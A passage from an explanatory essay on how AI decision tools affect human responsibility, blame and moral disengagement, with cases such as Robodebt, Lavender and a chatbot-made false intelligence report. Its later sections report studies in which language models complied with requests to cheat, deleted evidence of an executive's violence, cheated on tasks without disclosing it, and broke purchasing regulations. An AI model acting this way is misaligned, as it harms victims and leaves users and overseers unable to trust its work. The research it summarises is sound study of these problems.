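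That conclusion needs some caution because the people who personally delivered shocks took part in a separate, earlier study with a matching design. Caspar and colleagues also dropped 12 of their 40 participants from the brain analysis because they gave too few shocks to measure, so the results left out many of the people least willing to hurt anyone.

The commanders' reaction to the shock was no weaker when a robot replaced the human agent, and one of the brain responses that the researchers used to track how commanders processed the victim's pain was stronger. Perhaps people find it harder to share responsibility with a device than with another person, as the researchers had suspected, though the commanders' sense of agency showed no such difference. In this experiment the robot received the order, whereas the officer's system supplies it. Often software both supplies an operator's orders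 and carries them out, which the experiment didn't test.

### Whom other people blame

The evidence so far concerns what people feel. The officer may also care how others will treat him if the suspension proves wrong. If they are more lenient toward people who relied on a machine, he has a reason to use one to deflect blame.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this with real money in *Hiding Behind Machines*. Participants solved ten picture puzzles, knowing the result would affect another player's pay. Each then chose whether to let their own answers count or rely on an agent's. For some the agent was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The player whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the pay of the person who had made the choice.

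People who had delegated the puzzles to an algorithm fared significantly better than people who had delegated them to a human, but only when the delegation turned out badly. Participants apparently didn't expect this, since they were no more likely to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. They resemble the department head who buys a fraud system more than the officer who acts on its advice, because they handed over the whole task and couldn't step in later.

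People also blame an AI system more when they think it has something like a mind. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) showed 180 people scenarios based on real incidents and asked them to divide responsibility between the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. In one incident, at Stanford's medical centre in 2020, only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians were on the priority list for the first Covid vaccines, and the leadership blamed "very complex algorithms".

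In Joo's study, people assigned on average about 8% of the responsibility to the AI, 40% to the programmers, 35% to the company and 17% to the government. For each additional point they gave the AI on a seven-point scale of how much mind it seemed to have, they assigned it almost four percentage points more responsibility and the company about three fewer. The shares had to total 100%, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller one for someone else. Joo then varied the description, in one case presenting the AI as a tall 30-year-old with a dog and a favourite film, and again found that seeing a mind in it increased the blame it received. A company might therefore be blamed slightly less if it gave its system a name and a personality. Participants couldn't assign blame to the operator, so it is unclear whether he would be blamed less too.

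In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility*, by contrast, people who imagined working in a lending team that had done harm took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. Outsiders also held the employee more responsible in that case. In one study, 602 people read about an employee whose team had made a serious or a minor mistake. When the harm was serious, they rated the employee's responsibility at 66 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 51 with a human one. When it was minor, the gap was 11 points. The AI's perceived lack of freedom helped explain the result, but the researchers found no such role for its perceived lack of a mind.

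### Feeling responsible, expecting blame and getting it

These findings look contradictory partly because they concern different things. Felt responsibility is how responsible the officer thinks he is. Expected blame is how much he thinks others will blame him, and assigned blame is how much they actually do. Any of these can change without the others. Participants in the puzzle experiment received less blame when they relied on a machine, though they hadn't expected this. The Canadian judges and lawyers mentioned earlier, who preferred risk tools that many of them doubted, seem to have expected less blame, whatever they felt about their own responsibility.

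In one study in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility*, people who imagined being the employee with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 56, while people judging someone else in the same position gave a rating of 64. With a human teammate, the ratings were 45 and 55. In both cases, people assigned themselves less responsibility than outsiders did, by about the same amount.

Different comparisons can explain why the cadets felt less responsible with a machine and the imagined bank employees felt more responsible, but the findings on how others assign blame still conflict. The puzzle players were more lenient toward people who had relied on a machine, while observers of the lending team were harsher. A plausible explanation is that these people had different amounts of control. Someone who has handed a task over completely can't prevent the machine's mistake, so others may treat it as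 bad luck. Someone who stays in the team could have objected, and looks like the only one who could have if the AI has little freedom of its own. None of these experiments tested that explanation, and some evidence goes against it. Feier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who monitored an AI got less blame than people in all-human teams, and another in which feelings of responsibility and guilt hardly differed between human-AI and all-human teams.

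If the explanation is right, the officer should worry. He has the authority not to press the button, so other people will probably see him as the one who could have stopped the harm. He may feel less responsible because of the system and wrongly expect it to protect him from blame.

### When the blame lands on the person with least control

Blame can also fall on one person who had very little control, which is the reverse of diffusion. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and the organisation behind it.

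Christen and colleagues describe how this might happen to the supervisor of a defence system. A drone carrying a bomb is heading for a full stadium, and an AI system recommends bringing it down over a park because the data show few people there. The supervisor has almost no time and approves. But a kindergarten is holding its garden party in the park, and many children die. Christen and colleagues expect the public to blame the supervisor, who could hardly have second-guessed the recommendation, and warn that such people risk becoming "moral scapegoats".

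Their experiments suggest why supervisors are poorly placed to prevent such mistakes. In one, participants watched the start of recorded landings in a spaceship game and predicted whether each would end in a crash. They were right 68% of the time when a human expert was flying and 58% when an AI was, but they didn't notice they had done worse with the AI. In another, people choosing where to send a drone trusted an AI expert more than a human one but held it less morally responsible. An operator can therefore have good reason to follow a machine and bear most of the responsibility when it fails, despite having little ability to predict the failure.

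Diffusion of responsibility can occur in the same chain as a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. If an officer orders a suspension on an AI system's advice, and the developer, vendor, purchaser and manager each believe that he made the decision, they will feel little responsibility for it and will blame him when it goes wrong, even though he may have had only ten seconds to review each file. An organisation that wants to know which failure it has should find out how much each person could see and change before it asks how guilty they feel.

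### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved a long chain of people and machines, although its central system did simple arithmetic and was not modern AI. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid welfare by dividing a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so the method could produce debts that people didn't owe. For example, a cleaner might earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while she claimed benefits. The average would make it look as if she had hidden 500 dollars in every fortnight of her claim.

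Before the scheme, staff often checked such a mismatch, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Robodebt largely replaced that work with automatic letters and left people to prove that they owed nothing. The person accused of owing the money replaced the officer as the last safeguard in the chain. In a 2019 court case, the government conceded that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful.

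The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, asked ministers and officials what each of them had thought about the scheme. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet in 2015, said he had relied on officials' advice that it needed no new legislation. Yet government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry, a finding he rejected. Stuart Robert, a later minister in charge of the scheme, testified that he had defended it in public despite private misgivings because he thought a cabinet minister had to.

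The testimony shows who each man said made the decision, but it is poor evidence of what either felt at the time, since both spoke years later and had reputations to protect. If Morrison believed the advice, he made an error of judgment and had no guilt to suppress. Robert said he had doubts and carried on, which is closer to what Bandura described as duty to one's superiors without accountability for the effects, though a person can do that and still feel ashamed.

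### The false report about a Chinese ship

A chain that involved modern AI came to light in September 2026. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

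Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

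The account rests on four unnamed sources, not all of whom confirmed every detail. In the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources described the boarding party and two described the aircraft. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Ornedo (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that a defence official told the Daily Beast the military doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports.

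The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. If nothing in the report showed that its central finding came from a chatbot, the commanders would have believed they were acting on an analyst's advice rather than a machine's. People can lose track of where a claim came from in this way even when everyone in the chain feels fully responsible.

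Nothing public shows what the analyst thought. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. Under the stricter definition given earlier, it would count as automation bias only if the analyst had access to evidence against the chatbot's answer. Moral disengagement is even more speculative, because the analyst would have to have either doubted the finding or thought it wrong to pass it on unchecked, and then felt untroubled about passing it on.

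The press coverage is inconsistent about who made the mistake. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot misidentified the cargo, but the newspaper's one-line summary attributes the mistake to the analyst. If the boarding had gone ahead and people had died, the analyst would have been easy to blame. That might have been fair, since the analyst chose to ask a chatbot and then sent its answer up the chain. But CNN's sources also said that the military had no single set of standards for verifying AI output, and the people who could have written one were much further from the report.

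## How labels, scores and distance hide the harm and the victim

The report about the Chinese ship looked like any other, so its readers couldn't tell that a chatbot had supplied the central finding. The benefits officer's screen also leaves things out, mainly the cleaner herself. It shows him her name, a reference number, a score of 0.87 and a button. He might fully accept that stopping her payments was his decision and still feel untroubled, because nothing on the screen looks like harm.

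In Bandura's theory, euphemistic labelling, disregard or distortion of the consequences, dehumanisation, and blaming the victim change how a person sees an act and its victim, even if he never doubts his own responsibility.

### What the screen leaves out

If a supervisor told the officer in person, "Stop this woman's money, I think she's lying," the officer would hear an order and an accusation from someone he could question. On the screen, he reads much the same message in the form "Recommended action: suspend. Risk: 0.87."

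An order makes it obvious that somebody wants the thing done, so the person receiving it has to decide whether to obey. A recommendation reads more like information, so the officer can follow it without feeling that he is obeying anyone. A score is also harder to deny than an accusation. The cleaner can deny hiding her wages, but she can hardly deny a score of 0.87, because it only measures how closely her claim resembles past frauds.

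She also appears as the fourteenth row in a queue of forty. The officer has to open another tab to find out about her children and her changing hours, the details that would make her a particular person to him. When he presses the button, her row disappears and a counter drops from 40 to 39. He sees no other consequence, and the lower number looks like progress. Two weeks later the system may add "claimant failed to respond", which makes her seem at fault even if the letter went to an old address.

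A designer could build such a screen without wanting to hide harm. Queues and scores save time, and leaving out a name or photograph can protect people from an official's prejudices. Very few experiments have tested whether euphemism or dehumanisation in an AI interface makes operators harsher. Most of the evidence comes from people who hurt or judged others with no AI involved.

### Softer words

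Bandura collected military euphemisms such as "servicing the target", which makes bombing sound like a routine service. He cited a 1975 experiment by Diener and colleagues as evidence that people behave much more cruelly when an assault has a sanitised name than when it is called aggression.

Walker and colleagues' *Controlling the Narrative* (2021) asked some 1,900 US residents to judge actions under different descriptions. They judged an action more favourably if the description used an agreeable term such as "enhanced interrogation" in place of "torture". A detailed account of the action reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Participants also regarded both kinds of description as largely truthful. An operator would likewise have little reason to distrust the word "suspend", since he really is suspending the payments.

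Walker's participants judged acts they had only read about, whereas an operator performs the act himself. Until someone tests it properly, the idea that a screen's wording loosens an operator's restraint is a plausible extrapolation. Researchers could easily design an experiment that gives every participant the same AI advice about the same claimant, but labels the button "suspend" for half of them and "stop this family's income" for the rest.

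### An overheard remark

The classic experiment on dehumanisation also tested shared responsibility. In 1975 Bandura, Underwood and Fromson recruited people who believed they were finding out whether electric shocks improve decision-making. Working in teams, the participants supervised a group of problem solvers and chose how strong a shock to give for poor performance. No one actually received a shock.

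*The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing* (Webber, 2014) describes an experiment in which supervisors overheard a conversation about the people they were about to punish, through a microphone the researchers pretended to have left on by accident. Some supervisors heard that these people were perceptive and understanding, others heard that they were "an animalistic, rotten bunch", and the rest heard nothing about their qualities. The researchers also varied responsibility, so that some supervisors set the severity of the punishment personally and others set it jointly. This made six combinations of label and responsibility, each with ten opportunities to punish.

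*A Situationist Perspective on the Psychology of Evil* (Zimbardo, 2004) reports that the labels made no difference on the first trial. Afterwards, supervisors gave the "animals" stronger and stronger shocks over the ten trials. They gave the weakest shocks to the people they had heard praised, and the unlabelled group received shocks in between. Supervisors were also harsher when they shared responsibility, and much harsher still when they shared responsibility and the people they shocked had been called animals.

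A second experiment varied how well punishment worked. Supervisors avoided being harsh with people they had heard praised, even when shocks reliably improved performance. When shocks usually failed, supervisors rapidly increased them for people labelled "animals". Bandura thought supervisors took the failure to improve as further proof of guilt, so blaming the victims seems to have added to the effect of the label.

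The researchers also recorded how supervisors felt about punishing people, which makes the study better evidence of moral disengagement than many laboratory studies. When supervisors were personally responsible for the punishment and had heard the people they punished praised, they all disapproved of punishing them and rarely made excuses. Supervisors who had jointly punished people labeled "animals" often justified it, and those who made excuses had given stronger shocks. But someone who has given strong shocks has more to excuse, so the excuses may have followed the cruelty instead of permitting it.

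There was no difference on the first trial, so a study of operators in which each officer handled only one file could miss the effect of a label that would make him much harsher by the fortieth. Zimbardo argues that the shocks rose because aggression reinforces itself and becomes increasingly pleasurable. But the supervisors may have got used to giving shocks, or grown frustrated with people who kept failing.

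### Less than human, or just disliked

Zimbardo attributes the experiment's results to the single word "animals". But according to Webber, the researchers also called the victims "rotten". People can want to punish someone they consider rotten without doubting that he is human, so the harshness may have come from ordinary dislike.

*Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* examines whether such slurs lead to harm by making people seem less human or less likeable. Participants read quotations from voters who were reluctant to support two fictional political parties. One set compared the party's members to animals, while the other made similar complaints without the comparison. The slurs made participants more willing to endorse harm because the members seemed less likeable, not because they seemed less human. Brennan and colleagues (2024) likewise found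 that seeing undesirable traits in people predicted harsh treatment better than denying that they had human traits.

Brennan and colleagues also describe a form of dehumanisation in which people see others as similar to robots, with less warmth, depth and agency. This is closer to how a queue of reference numbers might make people see the cleaner. But if dislike matters more than dehumanisation, the reference number is probably a minor problem for her. A fraud score of 0.87 suggests that she is a cheat, which may harm her more than the score's numerical form does. The remedies would differ as well, since a photograph beside the score might help people see her as human without changing their suspicion that she is a cheat.

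Some evidence suggests that how human a victim seems also matters, not only how much people dislike it. Webber ran four experiments on killing insects, and three of them gave some of the insects human qualities. People were less willing to kill those insects, killed fewer of them, or felt guiltier about it, though the results varied between experiments, apparently depending on how easily participants could justify the killing as moral. These experiments are better evidence of how human qualities protect a victim than of what happens when someone takes those qualities away.

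The reason for the harm may matter too. Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims' Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All* summarises five experiments. In four of them, dehumanisation went with more instrumental violence, which is harm done to get something else, such as money. People were also more likely to support military strikes when the victims were dehumanised civilians. The officer has nothing against the cleaner and suspends her to get through his queue, so his case looks more like instrumental harm than punishment.

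People can also turn against a victim because they can't help her. In *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, Lerner and Simmons (1966) had 72 female students watch another student apparently receive painful shocks for making mistakes. The observers thought worse of her when they expected to see her suffer again and could do nothing about it. They weren't the ones hurting her, so the result may not carry over to operators. If it does, an officer who can't correct a wrong suspension might come to believe that claimants deserve what they get. Letting him correct it might make him more charitable.

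### Victims the operator can see

Bandura wrote that people find it easier to harm others when they can't see the suffering and when they are far from the effects of their actions. He cited a 1970 study by Tilker, which found that even a strong sense of responsibility did little to restrain people who couldn't see the harm they were doing. If that holds for operators, making the officer feel responsible won't be enough while the cleaner stays out of sight.

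*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* comes closest to testing how a screen can distance people from someone they harm. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she got a word test wrong. Some could see her, while others communicated with her only through text. Although they all knew she wasn't real, those who could see her were more stressed. The text version resembles office work, but the experiment had no AI adviser, and people who feel stressed may not refuse to continue.

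Physical distance usually hides the victim, but a military drone crew may watch a man for weeks from thousands of miles away, sometimes while he is with his children. After the strike, the crew must often look closely at the bodies to assess the result. According to Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), such surveillance often produces "cognitive combat intimacy" instead of detachment, and exposes crews to moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's values.

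Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in a study published in 2014, and 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was lower than the 10 to 18% usually found among troops returning from deployment, whose own lives had been in danger. Still, the distress some operators suffered is evidence against the simple claim that distance makes killing feel like a video game.

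The distress may not have restrained the crews, since they fired anyway, and their symptoms may have come from horrible images or exhausting shifts as much as from guilt. Crews have also used slang such as "bug splat" for people killed in strikes. They may use such words out of callousness, but also because they have seen exactly what happened and find it hard to bear.

### Lavender

Someone who approves names on a list is also far from the victims and may never see them. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described such a process in *Lavender*, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza and had worked with AI systems that generated targets. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and so as possible targets for air strikes.

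The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had picked someone or examining the underlying intelligence. One called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The officers said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Two said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

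In an account that the Guardian published the same day, one officer who had used Lavender said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of October 2023, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier.

That could be moral disengagement, if the machine's coldness spared him feelings that would otherwise have held him back. But he may have meant that it took revenge out of the decision. In that case, he felt easier because he thought the machine was fairer. The quotation fits both readings, and he may not have known which was true.

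In a statement to the Guardian, the army denied the central claims. It said it didn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agreed that software organised information about people and that humans approved the targets, but they disagreed about what the software was used to decide and how much the humans checked.

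The testimony comes from six people whom readers cannot identify or question. They chose to speak, so they may not be typical of the officers who did this work. But they described their own conduct in a very unflattering way, which people seldom do without reason. Their claim about civilian deaths has since received the strongest support. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and the army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack. This evidence doesn't confirm that reviews took 20 seconds.

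Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) says the army "reportedly" used AI to help choose targets. Later writers have been more definite and have disagreed more. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Neustein's opinion article *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026) treats the system as an inevitable part of the war.

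If the officers' account is accurate, they knew roughly how often the machine was wrong, so automation bias, which means trusting a machine too much, doesn't fully explain what they did. An officer who approved fifty names in a day could expect about five to be mistakes. He couldn't tell which five, so he could approve each name as probably right while knowing that the list included innocent people. Bandura would call that disregard of the consequences, although a tired officer under orders might feel dreadful about it and carry on.

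Only some of the language around these systems hides the victims. "Lavender" and "the Gospel", a related system that picks out buildings, are names that give no hint of killing. A pseudonymous book, which The Conversation attributes to the head of an Israeli intelligence unit, described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, which treats a safeguard as a delay. But Abraham's sources also described a system called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the army when a marked man had come home, often to his family. Whoever chose that name remembered that the man had children. The name reads more like mockery than euphemism, and it suggests that people can recognize a victim's humanity and harm him anyway.

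### Whether a score makes killing feel authorised

Filler mainly argues that AI can work as a "moral car wash". When an army puts calculations, confidence scores and validation steps between a commander and the use of force, the commander can experience violence as technically authorised instead of as his own act. He can tell himself that the system certified the risk as acceptable.

At each validation step, a commander answers a narrow question, such as whether the confidence score is high enough or whether the expected number of civilian deaths is below the limit. He can answer every question correctly without asking himself whether he should kill these people. He may even take pride in how carefully he followed the procedure. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) similarly argues that AI made mass bombing in Gaza look like thousands of legally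 defensible decisions.

One counterargument is that precise systems can make commanders weigh civilian harm more explicitly, and Filler accepts much of it. A commander who rejects a more precise system for a less discriminating human process may kill civilians he could have spared, and he is still responsible for their deaths. AI systems can also record what information a commander had and which options he rejected, so investigators can hold him to account. A written estimate of twelve civilian deaths is harder to overlook than a vague sense that the area is crowded. But Filler argues that although software can calculate a blast radius, it can't decide whether the military gain is worth those twelve lives.

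Filler offers no experiment showing that scores have this effect on commanders. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2026) also worries that decision-support systems can undermine people's moral agency, but attributes this partly to automation bias, which can occur without people making excuses for themselves.

The Belgian cadets at the radar screen felt less responsible when a coloured scale showed the risk to nearby allies, which fits Filler's argument. But the scale did not make them significantly readier to attack or significantly improve their choices. The people at risk appeared as grey squares, though, and they were allies, whom a cadet has more reason to protect than strangers.

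The cadets also had time to look at the risk scale. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control as AI shortens the time they have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, mostly checking that the target is a man, is unlikely to weigh the lives of the other people in the house, even if the screen shows an exact estimate of how many will die.

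## How vague goals and welcome advice make wrongdoing easier

Labels and scores can hide harm from an operator who never wanted to do any, but sometimes a person already wants something he would be ashamed to ask for. Suppose the head of the officer's department has to cut spending by a tenth before spring. He would never tell his staff to stop honest families' payments, but he can order a system that will "maximise recoveries" and not ask how.

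Someone who sets a vague goal has plausible deniability if honest families then lose their money, since he never asked for that. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and deliberately ignoring how they do it. Vagueness is less useful to the officer, because he receives advice instead of giving instructions. But a machine's advice can give him a moral justification for something he was already inclined to do.

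### Cheating by turning a dial

The best evidence on vague instructions comes from a dice game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed everyone the same ten die rolls on a screen and paid them according to the numbers they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

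Of the four groups the 597 participants were in, one reported the rolls themselves and the other three had a simple program do it. The rules group told the program what to report for each face of the die, so cheating required an explicit rule such as "when I roll a 1, report a 6". The training group picked one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The goal group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

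A second experiment, with 801 people, produced almost the same rates of honesty. The last column shows how many would have counted as honest if they had picked a setting at random.

| How people reported the rolls | Honest | Honest by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% | – |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% | – |
| By choosing training data | about 50% | 33% |
| By setting a goal dial | about 15% | 14% |

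The 15% figure makes the dial look worse than it was, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would probably have counted as a cheat. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of people turned it all the way to "maximize profit", far more than chance would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting them into honest and dishonest.

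Honesty fell from 95% to 75% in the rules group, where people had to spell out every lie, so plausible deniability can't explain the drop. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected it. Perhaps writing a rule for a roll that may never come up feels less like lying than misreporting the number on the screen. In a follow-up by Terrucha and Köbis, described in RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, delegating a choice also seemed to change what people chose, even though they kept full control of the instructions. So some of the cheating probably comes from delegation itself, and vagueness adds more.

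In the second experiment, about half the people chose to use the program, whichever controls it had. The researchers had expected more to choose it when the controls were vague, as with the dial or the training data. The head of department may likewise buy a system for ordinary reasons and only later discover how little he has to tell it.

These experiments don't establish that the dial eased anyone's conscience. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. The dial may also have changed what people thought was allowed, since an experimenter who offers a setting called "maximize profit" seems to present profit as a legitimate aim. Changing the label to "fully prioritize profit" gave similar results, but that label could also suggest that pursuing profit is allowed.

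### Asking in plain words

Most people now instruct AI systems by writing to them. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the dice game, both for a machine and for another person. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, though outside raters put the share at 40%. People asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. Cheating was much less common than with the dial, perhaps because people had to put the request into words.

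The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the written instructions and offered them a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. When the writer asked for as much cheating as possible, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% of the responses from the language model GPT-4.

A similar gap appeared in a game about tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and gave 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. 26% of people and 61% of GPT-4's responses complied with requests to declare nothing. The people writing the instructions did ask machines to cheat slightly more this time, telling them on average to declare 83% of the income, compared with 85% for humans.

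The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which largely complied too. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

Models differed widely in later tests. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models to protect a fictional bank's profits and obey its chief executive. The models then saw messages suggesting that he had badly hurt an employee who had found evidence of fraud, and that he wanted the employee's messages deleted. Twelve of the models deleted them in at least half of their ten runs. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in every run.

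Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to cover up violence in all ten runs, although it had carried out 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. A model that refuses to cover up violence can evidently still falsify a number when asked, which is much closer to what a department under pressure might want.

Newer models are harder to recruit into wrongdoing by asking openly. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) put 18 models in teams where a teammate pushed for an unsafe shortcut or hid a bad result. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted the unsafe pressure in 93 to 98% of tests and reported the misconduct every time. Some freely downloadable models did far worse. For example, gpt-oss-120b resisted the pressure in 59% of tests and reported the misconduct in 38%. However, the pressure came from a teammate, and a model might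 treat an instruction from its own user differently.

### Getting a cheat without asking for one

Someone who wants deniability sets a goal instead of openly asking for wrongdoing, and some current AI agents will cheat to reach it without any encouragement. *CheatBench* (2026) reports overall cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the task reduced the cheating but didn't end it.

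Asking a model beforehand what it would do may not help much. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared what five models chose in 200 written dilemmas with what they did in 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks. A model's stated willingness to take shortcuts was only weakly related to how often it cheated, though the comparison covered few models and the two tests used different tasks. Only 27% of the cheating episodes included a clear explanation of the conflict in the task, so users often wouldn't have learned of the cheating.

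The problem also occurs outside coding. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants and found that they broke regulations to give users what they wanted. Compliance rates differed by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions.

In the dice game, a person who chose "maximize profit" could guess what the program would do. When a manager tells an agent to "clear the backlog," the agent may cheat without his asking or knowing. If he had no reason to suspect it, he has at most made a mistake and has no guilt to suppress. But if he knows that agents do this and prefers not to check, he is behaving like the arms dealer who never wanted to know.

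Companies have already had trouble with loosely defined goals. The Max Planck Institute describes a ride-hailing algorithm that encouraged drivers to move to create a shortage and trigger higher fares. The institute thinks nobody told this system, or similar ones that set rents and fuel prices, to cheat. They probably just followed vague profit goals. Nothing public shows whether the people who set those goals foresaw the result.

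Even without setting a goal, a buyer can get dishonesty by choosing a supplier based on its results. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people looked at agents' past reports of die rolls and then picked one to report rolls for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. A department that compares fraud-detection systems only by how much money each one recovered could likewise end up choosing a dishonest one.

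### Handing a machine the moral decision

Dice games reward lying, but people may also want help with a decision that is merely uncomfortable. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman had people divide ten dollars between themselves and a stranger. They could involve ChatGPT, which completed the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the session much longer, yet about 35% chose to, and they gave significantly less money than those who didn't.

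Participants might have given less because something stood between them and the stranger, or because they felt a longer session entitled them to more. To separate these explanations from the effect of dealing with an apparent agent, the researchers had another group use an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps. The researchers concluded that people were shifting some of the moral responsibility to ChatGPT.

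People who would normally have given more were more likely to involve ChatGPT than selfish people were. This fits Bandura's theory quite well, because people with high standards have the most self-reproach to avoid.

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) examined a choice that didn't affect participants' own pay. In two studies with 5,639 participants in total, people chose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. They could also leave the choice to an AI system or, in other groups, to another participant. Those who did so never learned the outcome.

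In the first study, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to a person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. Some participants in the second study were told that the donation was only hypothetical. The prospect of a real donation seems to have made people slightly more willing to delegate to the AI (30% versus 26%) but less willing to delegate to a person (16% versus 21%).

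People also gave different reasons for delegating to an AI than for delegating to a person. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% expected a better decision and 44% mentioned responsibility. People who leave a choice to an AI can say they are being careful, instead of having to admit, as they would with a stranger, that they don't want to make it.

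Participants had no information about how good the AI was. It was a neural network that the researchers had trained on other participants' choices, so it imitated people much like them.

In the second study, some of this confidence appears to have been self-serving. Participants rated the AI's ability to make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could only delegate to a person, the average was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech randomly assigned participants to these groups, so needing an excuse appears to have raised participants' opinion of the AI.

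That effect was small, and even the highest average was below the middle of the scale. Most people made the decision themselves. Those who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI, but they may have felt less responsible from the start. The choice also involved no wrongdoing, since either donation would help children.

### Advice people want to hear

The officer reads a recommendation but must still decide and act himself. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) studied people in that position by giving them written advice before a dice game. The 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, earning 50 pence for a 1 and £3 for a 6. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest reports would average 3.5.

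Some of the advice encouraged lying and some encouraged honesty. People wrote half of it, and the rest came from GPT-J, an early language model the researchers had trained on the human examples. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes an earlier version of the experiment with an older model, GPT-2.

Participants who got no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already lying. Advice to lie raised the average to 4.59 when an AI wrote it and 4.58 when a human did. Knowing the source made no difference, as people who knew an AI had written the advice averaged 4.61. Those who didn't know guessed the author correctly only half the time.

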